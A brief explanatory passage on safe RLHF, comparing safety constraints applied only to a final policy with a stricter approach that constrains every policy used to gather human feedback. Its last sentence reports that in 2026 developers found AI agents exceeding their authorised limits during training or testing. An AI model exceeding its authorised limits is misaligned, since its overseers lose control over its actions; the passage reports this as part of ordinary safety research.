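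Milosevic and colleagues class this kind of fine-tuning with simulator training, where only the final policy has to be safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is stricter and requires every policy used to collect human feedback to meet the limits too. The difference matters more once a language model can act during training instead of only writing text. Safe RLHF covered single responses, not longer conversations or tasks. In 2026, developers reported that AI agents had exceeded their authorised limits during training or testing, but it isn't clear whether any developer adopted constrained optimisation in response.
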